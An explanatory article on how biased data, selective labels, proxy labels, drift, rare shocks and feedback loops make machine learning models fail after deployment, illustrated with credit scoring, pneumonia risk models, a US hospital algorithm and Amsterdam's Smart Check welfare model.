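# How Biased Data, Drift, Extreme Events and Feedback Loops Cause AI Systems to Fail

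## What is a data-generating process, and what does a model assume about it?

Machine learning is a way of making prediction rules from recorded examples. To separate good loan applications from bad ones, a learning algorithm goes through past loans and picks the rule that would have best predicted their outcomes, so a programmer doesn't have to write the criteria. The lender then uses that rule, called the model, to assess new applications. Spam filters, medical risk scores and language models are made in roughly the same way, and they all depend on new cases resembling the old ones. When they don't, a model can fail even if its code has no bugs and nobody attacks it.

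The data-generating process is everything that determines which cases occur, what someone records about them and what outcome follows. For a lender, it includes who needs money this year, who sees the advertisement, what the application form asks, whether employers are hiring and the terms of the loan. Nobody can write all of that down, so statisticians represent it with a joint probability distribution, P(x, y). Here x is the input, say an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower falls three months behind and 0 if not. P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two.

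### What 5% error on a test set means

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. The learner receives n examples, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). A loss function puts a price on mistakes; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For any candidate rule h the algorithm can compute the average loss on the sample,

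(1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and it searches for a rule that makes this small. The lender cares about a different quantity, the expected loss, which is the average over all the cases that P(x, y) could produce, next month's included. Nobody can observe it. The sample average is a flattering substitute, because the algorithm chose the rule for its fit to those very examples. Seldin's extreme case is a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar past example: on its own training data it makes no errors at all.

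This is why models are tested on held-out data. Suppose the lender has 50,000 finished loans, fits a model on 40,000 of them and tests it on the other 10,000, getting 500 wrong. Those 10,000 loans had no part in choosing the model, so each prediction is like a coin flip that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the expected loss, and 5% is an unbiased estimate of that probability. With 10,000 flips, the true figure very probably lies between 4.6% and 5.4%. The estimate is no longer unbiased if the lender tries twenty models on the same 10,000 loans and keeps the best, because part of that model's score is luck. The lender can measure how much only by testing the model on new loans.

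An error rate of 5% is not necessarily good. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, examined 92,258 unsecured loans from a major UK bank, of which 8.86% went bad. A rule that predicted repayment for everybody would have been wrong about only that 8.86%.

### The assumption underneath

All this arithmetic assumes that the training cases, the test cases and the cases the model will meet in use are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The training distribution, meaning the probabilities behind the data the model learned from, must therefore be the same as the deployment distribution, meaning the probabilities behind the data it meets in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this assumption a contract that deployment often breaks, and Hand suspected that it fails more often than it holds. Hand also cites Hoadley's remark that a test sample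 is supposed to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the current one. Collecting more data does not fix this. A million test loans would estimate the lender's error rate to within a twentieth of a percentage point, but only for the population that supplied the loans.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the test conditions as part of the claim. A good result for an automated car covers only the places, weather and traffic in which it was tested, and extending the result to other conditions requires more evidence. The same holds for a language model, where x is a prompt and y an acceptable answer. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) defines the gap as performance in deployment minus performance on the benchmark, and splits it into one contribution for each assumption the benchmark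 makes. The split is only approximate, because the contributions depend on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. It is meant to rank the assumptions so that a hospital knows which to test first.

Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did. In the 1970s, James Heckman worked out how to correct a linear model when outcomes are available only for a selected part of the population. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they turned down, which they call reject inference. A workshop at the 2006 Neural Information Processing Systems conference brought several such problems together and led to a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, which gave the subject its name. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers still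 used half a dozen other names, including "fracture points" and "changing environments", and sometimes gave one term two incompatible meanings. They proposed that dataset shift should mean any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution where the model is used.

### Two ways to split the distribution

A joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

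In the left-hand split, P(x) describes which inputs turn up, and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is given the input. In the right-hand split, P(y) describes how common each outcome is, and P(x | y) describes which inputs are typical of it. Both splits are always mathematically valid, but they differ in which part is likely to stay the same when the world changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie that difference to causation. A disease causes symptoms, so in diagnosis P(x | y) tends to be stable. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. When 5% of patients have flu, a feverish patient has about a 30% chance of having it. When 20% have flu, the chance is 67%. P(y | x) has more than doubled, although P(x | y) has not changed. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, warns that a model of P(y | x) that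 works well while nothing changes may be the wrong thing to rely on when something does.

In lending, the left-hand split is usually the natural one, because circumstances lead to default rather than the reverse. It also explains the lender's 5% error rate, which is an average of the error rates for each kind of applicant, weighted by that kind's share of the loans. Say 90% of the test loans went to people with steady wages, for whom the model errs 3% of the time, and 10% to people with irregular earnings, for whom it errs 23% of the time. The overall error rate is then 2.7% + 2.3% = 5%. If people with irregular earnings become 40% of borrowers, it rises to 11%, even though the model is the same and everybody repays just as they would have before.

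### Four ways the 5% stops describing deployment

**Bias.** The lender finds out whether a loan goes bad only if it made the loan. Such outcomes are called selective labels. The 10,000 test loans came through the same filter as the 40,000 training loans, so the two sets resemble each other but not the people who apply. Data are biased in this sense when they systematically misrepresent the population of interest, whatever the sample size. Few lenders can measure this bias, because that means lending to people they expect to default. Monedo, a financial technology company, approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 that Monedo had accepted in the ordinary way.

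**Drift.** Drift is a change over time in the deployment distribution, and it makes even a perfectly representative dataset out of date. Hand shows it in the UK bank's records from 1993 to 1997. A rule built at the start made more mistakes as the years went by, and since the rule stayed fixed, the customers must have changed. Lenders cannot simply update the rule as customers change, because they learn the outcomes late. The bank's loans ran for 24 months, so an unbiased set of 5,000 finished loans was complete only two years after the 5,000th customer signed. By then the bank was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, which is also about where an elaborate model's advantage over a simple linear one began to fade. The delay persists in the lending set-up of *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), where the outcomes needed to recalibrate a model arrive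 two years after it ships.

Ordinary events can change the data-generating process. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which gradually make an old rule based on income unreliable. The paper classifies this as a change in the inputs alone, but if prices rise along with wages, the same income also comes to imply a different risk. *Comment*, a published reply to Hand on credit scoring, adds that lenders can change their systems and procedures at any time, which abruptly changes the recorded data even if the applicants haven't changed.

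**Extreme events** are so rare or so intense that the training and test data contain few or no examples of them. If a financial crash has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, the lender's five years of loan records will contain no crash about nine times in ten. More loans from the same five years would not help, because loans are not independent where crashes are concerned. Ten thousand borrowers' individual misfortunes may be separate draws, but the borrowers all share one economy, so the lender has only five years of evidence about crashes. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that perfect behaviour across the whole range of the training data need not constrain what a model does outside that range. Because extreme events are rare, there is also little direct evidence of how models handle them, and the tests of severe shift in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features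 in Governed Credit Scoring* cover only two macroeconomic episodes.

The relation between x and y may also be different after a crash. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) applies a model of loans from 2006 to loans from 2010, after the financial crisis. The overall default rate had fallen from 2.88% to 0.58%, but among borrowers with credit scores below 706, the model predicted a rate of 2.4% and the actual rate was 2.77%. The error was modest, but it ran against the overall trend, and a lender watching only the overall rate would have had no reason to look for it.

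**Feedback.** The lender's own model can cause the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. This changes P(y | x), because the same person is more likely to default on a more expensive loan. In the simulated market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), P(x) changes instead. The chance of default at a given risk score is constant, but the lender's model affects who borrows, and a high-risk group's share can climb towards 80%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that a bank could deal with the pricing effect by making its predictions conditional on the interest rate, and regards applicants who rearrange their finances to suit the model as the harder problem.

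A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. In a hospital example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a warning that a patient will be readmitted prompts care that prevents the readmission, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Whether predictions cause or prevent outcomes, the deployment distribution depends on the model, so a test on data from before the launch estimates the error rate the model would have if launching it didn't change the data. A feedback loop is the full cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that people later use to run, evaluate or retrain it.

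Real cases combine these problems. When the lender refuses someone, its data lacks that person's loan outcome, which makes the data biased. When the lender retrains its model on that data, its earlier refusals affect who gets the next loan, creating a feedback loop.

### Software faults and attacks

A monitor that compares this week's inputs with last month's can raise the same alarm for a recession and for a broken database job. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) divide the possible causes into software faults, data-quality problems and natural change in the environment. If the overnight job that computes applicants' average balances fails, the model receives stale numbers and its predictions shift, even though nothing has happened to the applicants. The remedy in this case is to repair the job, because retraining would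 fit the model to the faulty data. Leest and colleagues propose tracing an alarm back through the system and ruling out internal causes before considering outside events. They illustrate this procedure with a customer-retention example but have not yet evaluated it, and they acknowledge that some shifts will remain unexplained.

Deliberate attacks are harder to separate from dataset shift. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, discuss images with added noise that no human would notice but that makes a model confidently wrong. They regard this as a separate weakness in how the model fits its data, which can remain after a developer has corrected for dataset shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, however, count spam and network intrusion as dataset shift, because the attacker keeps changing the cases the model receives.

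In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank explains that customers could raise their credit limit by passing more money through their accounts once they understood that the score rewarded it. The bank capped the effect and now takes 85% of the final score from credit reference bureau data and 15% from its own. The case is borderline, but it counts as feedback because the customers responded to a rule, much as they would to a price, and didn't break into anything. They can respond to the new formula too.

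## How does biased data get into a model, and why do test scores miss it?

In statistics, data is biased when it is wrong in a consistent direction, which can happen without anybody being prejudiced. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses y* for the outcome people care about, such as how ill a patient is, and y for the outcome somebody recorded, such as the patient's medical bill. A model learns to predict y from the recorded cases, so it inherits any systematic difference between y and y*, or between those cases and the ones it will be used on.

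Test scores miss bias in the data because developers usually make the test set by setting aside part of the same data. The random error in a score calculated from n cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many cases halve it, but systematic error doesn't shrink. If a clinic's scale reads two kilos too high, the average weight of a million patients will be very precise but still two kilos too high. A model that predicts the scale's readings perfectly will overstate every patient's weight by two kilos and still get a perfect test score, because the test weights came from the same scale.

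Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome without error, and ask what would still be wrong with using it. A better score cannot fix the problems that remain.

### Unrepresentative samples

A sample is unrepresentative if some kinds of case are more likely to get into it than others. As Saria and Subbaswamy point out, a model can do very badly on a group with few examples and still have a good average score. The average gets worse wherever that group is more common, as it did for the lender when more of its borrowers had irregular earnings. Developers can catch this by measuring each group separately, if they know which groups to check and have enough cases from each.

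Separate measurements don't help when the whole dataset comes from one place. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model performed well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Only external validation, which tests a model on data from a place or period that had no part in building it, exposed the problem.

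One explanation for such a drop is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 X-rays from a hospital where 40% of the patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a clinic where 5% do. The two sites use different machines, so their images look slightly different. A model could use those differences instead of the appearance of the lungs, and give every hospital image a high pneumonia score.

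A common measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The machine-recognising model gets 0.75 on the pooled images, but only 0.5 within either site, because it gives every patient there the same score. Testing the model on a held-out random fifth of the pooled images wouldn't reveal this failure, and neither would collecting another 100,000 images from the same two sites.

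By 2019 researchers had many methods for adapting a model to a new site, but Saria and Subbaswamy objected that most of them need data from that site, and a developer can't have data from every hospital that might use the model. They proposed drawing a causal diagram in advance, marking the relationships likely to differ between sites, and building a model that doesn't depend on them. This is hard because the developer has to anticipate those differences before seeing the model fail.

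### Faulty measurement

Even a representative set of patients can have bad records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from a mid-1990s project. 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120. Zero apparently meant that the heart rate was unmeasured or assumed to be normal.

Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because their model shows the effect of each input as a graph, and the graph for heart rate had an odd shape. The test score didn't reveal it because the 4,352 test patients came from the same records, where a normal heart rate was recorded as zero. But if a hospital connected this model to a bedside monitor, a healthy patient's reading of 72 would fall in a range where the training data had no patients.

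Missing values can also carry information. Blood urea nitrogen is a laboratory measure that rises with kidney damage, among other things. The model gave a lower risk to patients without a measurement, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors don't usually order the test for people who look healthy. If so, a missing value reflects a doctor's opinion of the patient, which helps prediction until the hospital starts testing everybody.

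Measurement errors do the most damage when they depend on who the patient is. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, consensus recommendations from December 2024, warns that instruments may perform differently between groups and recommends that dataset publishers explain who chose the labels and how they produced them. An instrument that misreads everybody at random mostly adds noise, which more data can average out. If it reads high for only one group, the model learns a difference that doesn't exist, and more data reinforces it.

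### Proxy labels

Sometimes the data are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case comes from American hospitals, which run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and nursing time. Places on these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to decide which patients to enrol.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these products. They obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with medical records and insurance claims. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending from the previous year's claims, without using race.

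The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

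The two results fit together because the health system spends $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues look to earlier research for other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are. The usual tests couldn't show this because they measure how well a model predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries used that measure when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

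Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label and tested them on a third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
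| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting what it was trained on, whether cost or illness. Test scores can't settle which one to use, because somebody first has to decide what the programme is for. Choosing illness over cost nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the top group, even though the models' predictions are highly correlated.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how changing the label would affect enrolment. The hospital had enrolled patients in 1.3% of the yearly records, and 19.2% of those records were for Black patients. Filling the same number of places with the patients with the highest predicted costs would have made that share 17.2%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. Doctors could see the score when they made the real enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a small part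 of the gap. The paper's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that didn't change the label. It repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, the company and the researchers were planning to add better health measures to a later version. Under the 2024 consensus recommendations, a dataset's documentation should warn about proxy labels, and the example given is medical cost as a proxy for medical need.

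Giving the model more inputs does not fix a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) questions the common belief that extra information never makes a prediction worse. With the cost label, for example, extra information could do harm. People who live far from a clinic probably go less often, so distance would help a model predict spending. Adding distance would improve the model's score on cost but move remote patients further down the list, however ill they were.

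### Selective labels

A lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem and studied it in bail decisions, where a court can see whether defendants fail to appear only if the judge releases them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves 600, and 30 of them, or 5%, default. It refuses 400 who would have defaulted at a rate of 20%, which makes another 80. The true rate among applicants is therefore 110 in 1,000:

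0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

The lender's data show a rate of 5%. Its records contain every number on the left side of that equation except the 20%. Because the records don't rule out any value from 0% to 100% for that number, the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

If the lender sets aside 120 of the 600 loans as a test set, the test set will also have a default rate of about 5%. A model that predicts repayment for everyone will then have a test error of about 5%, but it would be wrong for about 11% of applicants. Adding more loans of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 11%.

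This problem matters when the model replaces the old approval process, but not when that process stays in place and the model is used only on people who pass it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student consulting on small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants the officers had rejected, because those applicants never received loans.

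Suppose a new model in the example would approve 500 of the 600 earlier borrowers, including 20 who defaulted, and 100 of the people the officers refused. We don't know how many of those 100 would default, so the default rate among the model's 600 loans could be anywhere from 3.3% to 20%, compared with 5% for the officers. D'Amour explains a 2025 result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which shows that the width of such a range depends on how many people the model would accept that the humans refused. A model that would approve only a few of those people is therefore easier to evaluate than one that would approve many.

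The lender can narrow the range by making assumptions. If the old decisions depended only on the recorded inputs, approved applicants can stand in for refused applicants with the same inputs. This fails in an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, where staff turn somebody down because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's inputs. Refused applicants then differ from approved ones who look identical in the data. The method also fails if the lender refused everybody of a certain kind, because no approved applicants can stand in for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise reports that the data give only a range of answers if a judge or loan officer saw something the algorithm can't see. A single answer requires the assumption that the recorded inputs explain the selection, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance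 of approval.

The error can be much larger than in the example. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants with a model and retrained it on the results. When tested on previously accepted customers, the final model seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans. On a representative sample of applicants, it let through 21%. For one input, the values most common among applicants never occurred among accepted customers. At Monedo, the Spanish lender with the randomly approved loans, tests on accepted customers were typically off by 0.12 in estimating the model's real AUC.

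Most lenders have no loans granted at random to check against, but *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found a partial substitute in American credit files, which continue after a lender refuses an application. People whose applications had failed later defaulted more often on their other credit products. This evidence is indirect, because a missed credit card payment is only a proxy for what someone would have done with a mortgage, but it supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites further research in which tests on approved borrowers gave wrong estimates of both accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants.

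### Past decisions mixed into the outcome

The pneumonia records included every patient's outcome, but the hospital's care had already affected those outcomes. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, to help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. One of the methods being tested produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.

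Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care. The data therefore showed their risk with intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know their risk without it. Suppose an asthmatic's chance of dying is 5% in intensive care and 25% at home, compared with 11% for the average patient. A model that learns the 5% figure will rank asthmatics among the lowest-risk patients, and a hospital that follows it will send them home, where their risk is 25%.

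A test set can't expose this error, and the error may even raise a model's score. The asthmatics in the test set had also gone to intensive care, so a model that called them low-risk was right about them. In an AAAS conference abstract on intelligible machine learning, Caruana recalls that the team didn't trust its models on high test accuracy alone, and that doctors explained the rule when the team showed it to them.

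The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one of the datasets, it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs. The team decided against using the network on patients. It had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected that, but they worried that it might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also get prompt and aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with a lower risk from pneumonia. The hospital trial went ahead only with models that people could read, although the case is often told as a story about a dangerous AI system.

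Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same patients, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. The model again found that asthma appeared to lower the risk, and it found the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing the model. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but checking the new version is harder because an experiment that withheld care from asthmatics would be unethical.

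In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model is right for an insurer. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they normally get, and the records are not biased for that question.

Guerdan and colleagues find the same problem wherever an organisation offers help to people at high risk. If a school tutors its weakest pupils, some of them will pass because of the tutoring. A model trained on the school's records will then underestimate the risk of failure for the pupils who benefit most from tutoring, and may recommend ending their tutoring.

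### Language models

A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text, so its data-generating process includes who writes, what they write about and which texts a developer collects. Suppose a popular misconception appears in the collected text nine times for every one time the correct statement appears. If the model gives the misconception a probability p, its average loss on these passages is

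−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9. The model predicts best by repeating the misconception nine times out of ten. Text held out from the same collection has the same nine-to-one ratio, so it rewards the same behaviour, and ten times as much text would only bring p closer to 0.9. Developers do train chat models further on selected answers and human ratings, which can correct the misconception if the people doing the selecting and rating know better.

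*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) considers a public service that replaces its staff with automated agents. If the agents were trained on the prestigious form of a language, they may misunderstand the people who most need welfare and speak only a colloquial form. A high success rate on held-out conversations won't reveal this problem if those people are missing from the conversations. The paper recommends testing a chatbot separately on misspellings, varied grammar and different dialects.

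Human ratings are often proxy labels. Websites that filter toxic comments train their models on the judgements of paid annotators. Guerdan and colleagues note that these judgements vary with who the annotators are, the context they see and how the instructions describe the task. If most annotators mistake a friendly insult in an unfamiliar dialect for abuse, a model that makes the same mistake will agree with them and score well. Hiring more annotators with the same background would make the average rating steadier but not more correct.

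### Biased data and unfair outcomes

Statistical bias and unfairness often occur together, but either can exist without the other. Recording normal heart rates as zero is a systematic error, but it doesn't obviously wrong any group of people. Conversely, suppose a lender has perfect records for every applicant, and people from a poor district default more often because employers there pay less. Better data cannot settle whether the lender should refuse these people, charge them more or share the cost among all its customers, because that is a question about justice. Obermeyer and colleagues make a related point about credit scores, which predict outcomes tied to income and so carry over inequalities in jobs and pay.

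The hospital algorithm involved both statistical bias and unequal care. Its spending data accurately recorded an unequal health system, but they became biased when the developer used them to measure illness. A hospital could have used the same figures to forecast its budget without statistical bias, although they would still have reflected unequal care.

It can be hard to tell which problem a dataset has. If it shows less of a disease in one group, the group may be healthier, or doctors may be missing the disease. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't distinguish the two. Sometimes a second measure of health helps, as the chronic illness counts did for Obermeyer and colleagues. Otherwise someone may have to go back and examine the patients.

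## How is biased data found, and do the corrections hold after deployment?

An ordinary test set shares the faults of the training data, so an auditor needs other information to find bias. The auditor can score the model on each subgroup separately, test it on data from another place or period, or compare its predictions with a separate measure of the outcome people care about.

### Finding the bias

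Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 5% of its cases and 96.8% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 96.8% ≈ 95%.

If the model did as well on the small group as on everyone else, its overall score would rise by less than two points, so a developer who watches only that score has little reason to suspect a problem.

Scoring the small group separately exposes the problem, but it takes a lot of data. A random test set of 1,000 cases contains about 50 from that group. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 percentage points for a measured accuracy of 60% on 50 cases, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To get within three points, the auditor needs about 1,000 cases from the group, which would take a random test set of about 20,000. Checking many groups also produces false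 alarms. With twenty groups and the usual 5% significance level, chance alone will make about one of them look different.

Evaluators can't break a model's score down by an attribute that wasn't recorded. For example, a welfare office that doesn't record which applicants have a disability can't find out whether its model treats them differently. The model may still do so, because other inputs, such as gaps in employment, partly reveal disability.

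External validation can catch a model that has learned the peculiarities of one hospital's X-ray machines. Outside researchers also used it to show that a sepsis warning model from the American company Epic was much less accurate than advertised. But it can't catch a fault that exists at both the original site and the test site. The hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending would have passed a test of its spending predictions at many other American hospitals, because spending understates Black patients' illness there too.

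Obermeyer and colleagues found that fault only because they had a separate measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses. A separate measure can also be flawed. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, for instance, the count understates the gap in health between them.

### Correcting it

The most direct correction is to use a better label, such as the mix of predicted health and predicted cost that the hospital algorithm's manufacturer tried. This works if the new label is closer to what people care about.

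If the bias comes from the sample, the developer can collect new data, provided that the people missing from the sample can be reached and the new cases resemble future ones. This can be expensive. When Monedo granted loans at random in Spain to collect such data, about two thirds of them went bad.

Reweighting is cheaper because it uses existing records. The learning algorithm multiplies each case's loss by a weight, so that some cases count for more:

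(1/n) Σ wᵢ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Developers can correct an unrepresentative sample by giving each record a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. If young people are 30% of applicants but 10% of the records, each young person's record gets a weight of 3 and everyone else's gets 0.78. This assumes that the young people in the records resemble the ones who are missing, and it cannot help a group with no records. Unequal weights also make the results noisier. In this example, 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 690 unweighted ones.

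Another set of weights deals with labels that are unfavourable to one group more often than to another. For group g and label y, a common choice is

w(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y).

Each weight is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it is in the data. Suppose a welfare office has files on 500 citizens and 500 foreigners, and its investigators marked 200 of the citizens and 300 of the foreigners as suspicious. A suspicious citizen's file gets a weight of 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, and a suspicious foreigner's gets 0.25/0.3 = 0.83. Unsuspicious files get 0.83 for citizens and 1.25 for foreigners. After weighting, each group counts as having 250 suspicious members. This is the right correction if the investigators were prejudiced. If foreigners did make more mistakes, perhaps because the form was in a language they read badly, the weights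 create a new error in the opposite direction.

The office could also keep the same model and set a separate threshold for each group, so that a foreigner needs a higher score than a citizen before anyone investigates. This works only if the office knows each person's group when it makes the decision and can legally use that information. The score must also rank people sensibly within each group, because changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

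### Why fairness measures conflict

Correcting bias requires a definition of fairness, and several reasonable definitions are incompatible. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts. Mistakes appear in 200 applications from the northern district and 400 from the southern district. In both districts, a model flags 80% of the applications with mistakes and 10% of the correct ones.

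In the north, that produces 160 justified flags and 80 wrong ones, so a third of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. In the south, it produces 320 justified flags and 60 wrong ones, so the share is only 16%. The office could raise the southern share to a third by catching only 30% of the mistakes there (120 justified flags and 60 wrong ones), but it would then miss the other 70%.

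If p is the share of applications with mistakes, known as the base rate, and d is the share of flags that are wrong, then for each district

share of correct applications flagged = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × share of mistakes caught.

When p differs between groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal across groups unless the model never flags a correct application or never catches a mistake. This follows from arithmetic, so more data doesn't help.

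### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. An investigator could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, summon them or visit their home, but a flag didn't mean rejection. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from the city's code, documents and results.

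Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues had applied to pneumonia. Its 15 inputs did not include gender or nationality, though the designers knew that other inputs might act as proxies for them. It learned from past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

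The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

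The model appears to disadvantage Dutch applicants when measured by the false discovery rate, but non-Dutch applicants when measured by the other three metrics. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60% for the two groups, so any realistic model would have produced this conflict.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But the measure divides by all applicants, including those who did make mistakes, so equal shares can still leave applicants who made no mistakes facing unequal risks. At these base rates, if 14% of each group were wrongly flagged, the risk would be 35% for a non-Dutch applicant who made no mistakes and 26% for a Dutch one.

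Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they seemed less likely to investigate non-Dutch applicants needlessly than Dutch ones. So although the model learned from the caseworkers' files, it hadn't simply copied their pattern of mistakes.

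The city then reweighted the training data in the same directions as in the example above. Investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality counted for more and those with a non-Western nationality for less, and the reverse applied to applicants who were not investigation-worthy. On the pre-pilot data, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did an existing disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city hadn't tried to correct. The formula rules out equalising everything at once, but a better model could still narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

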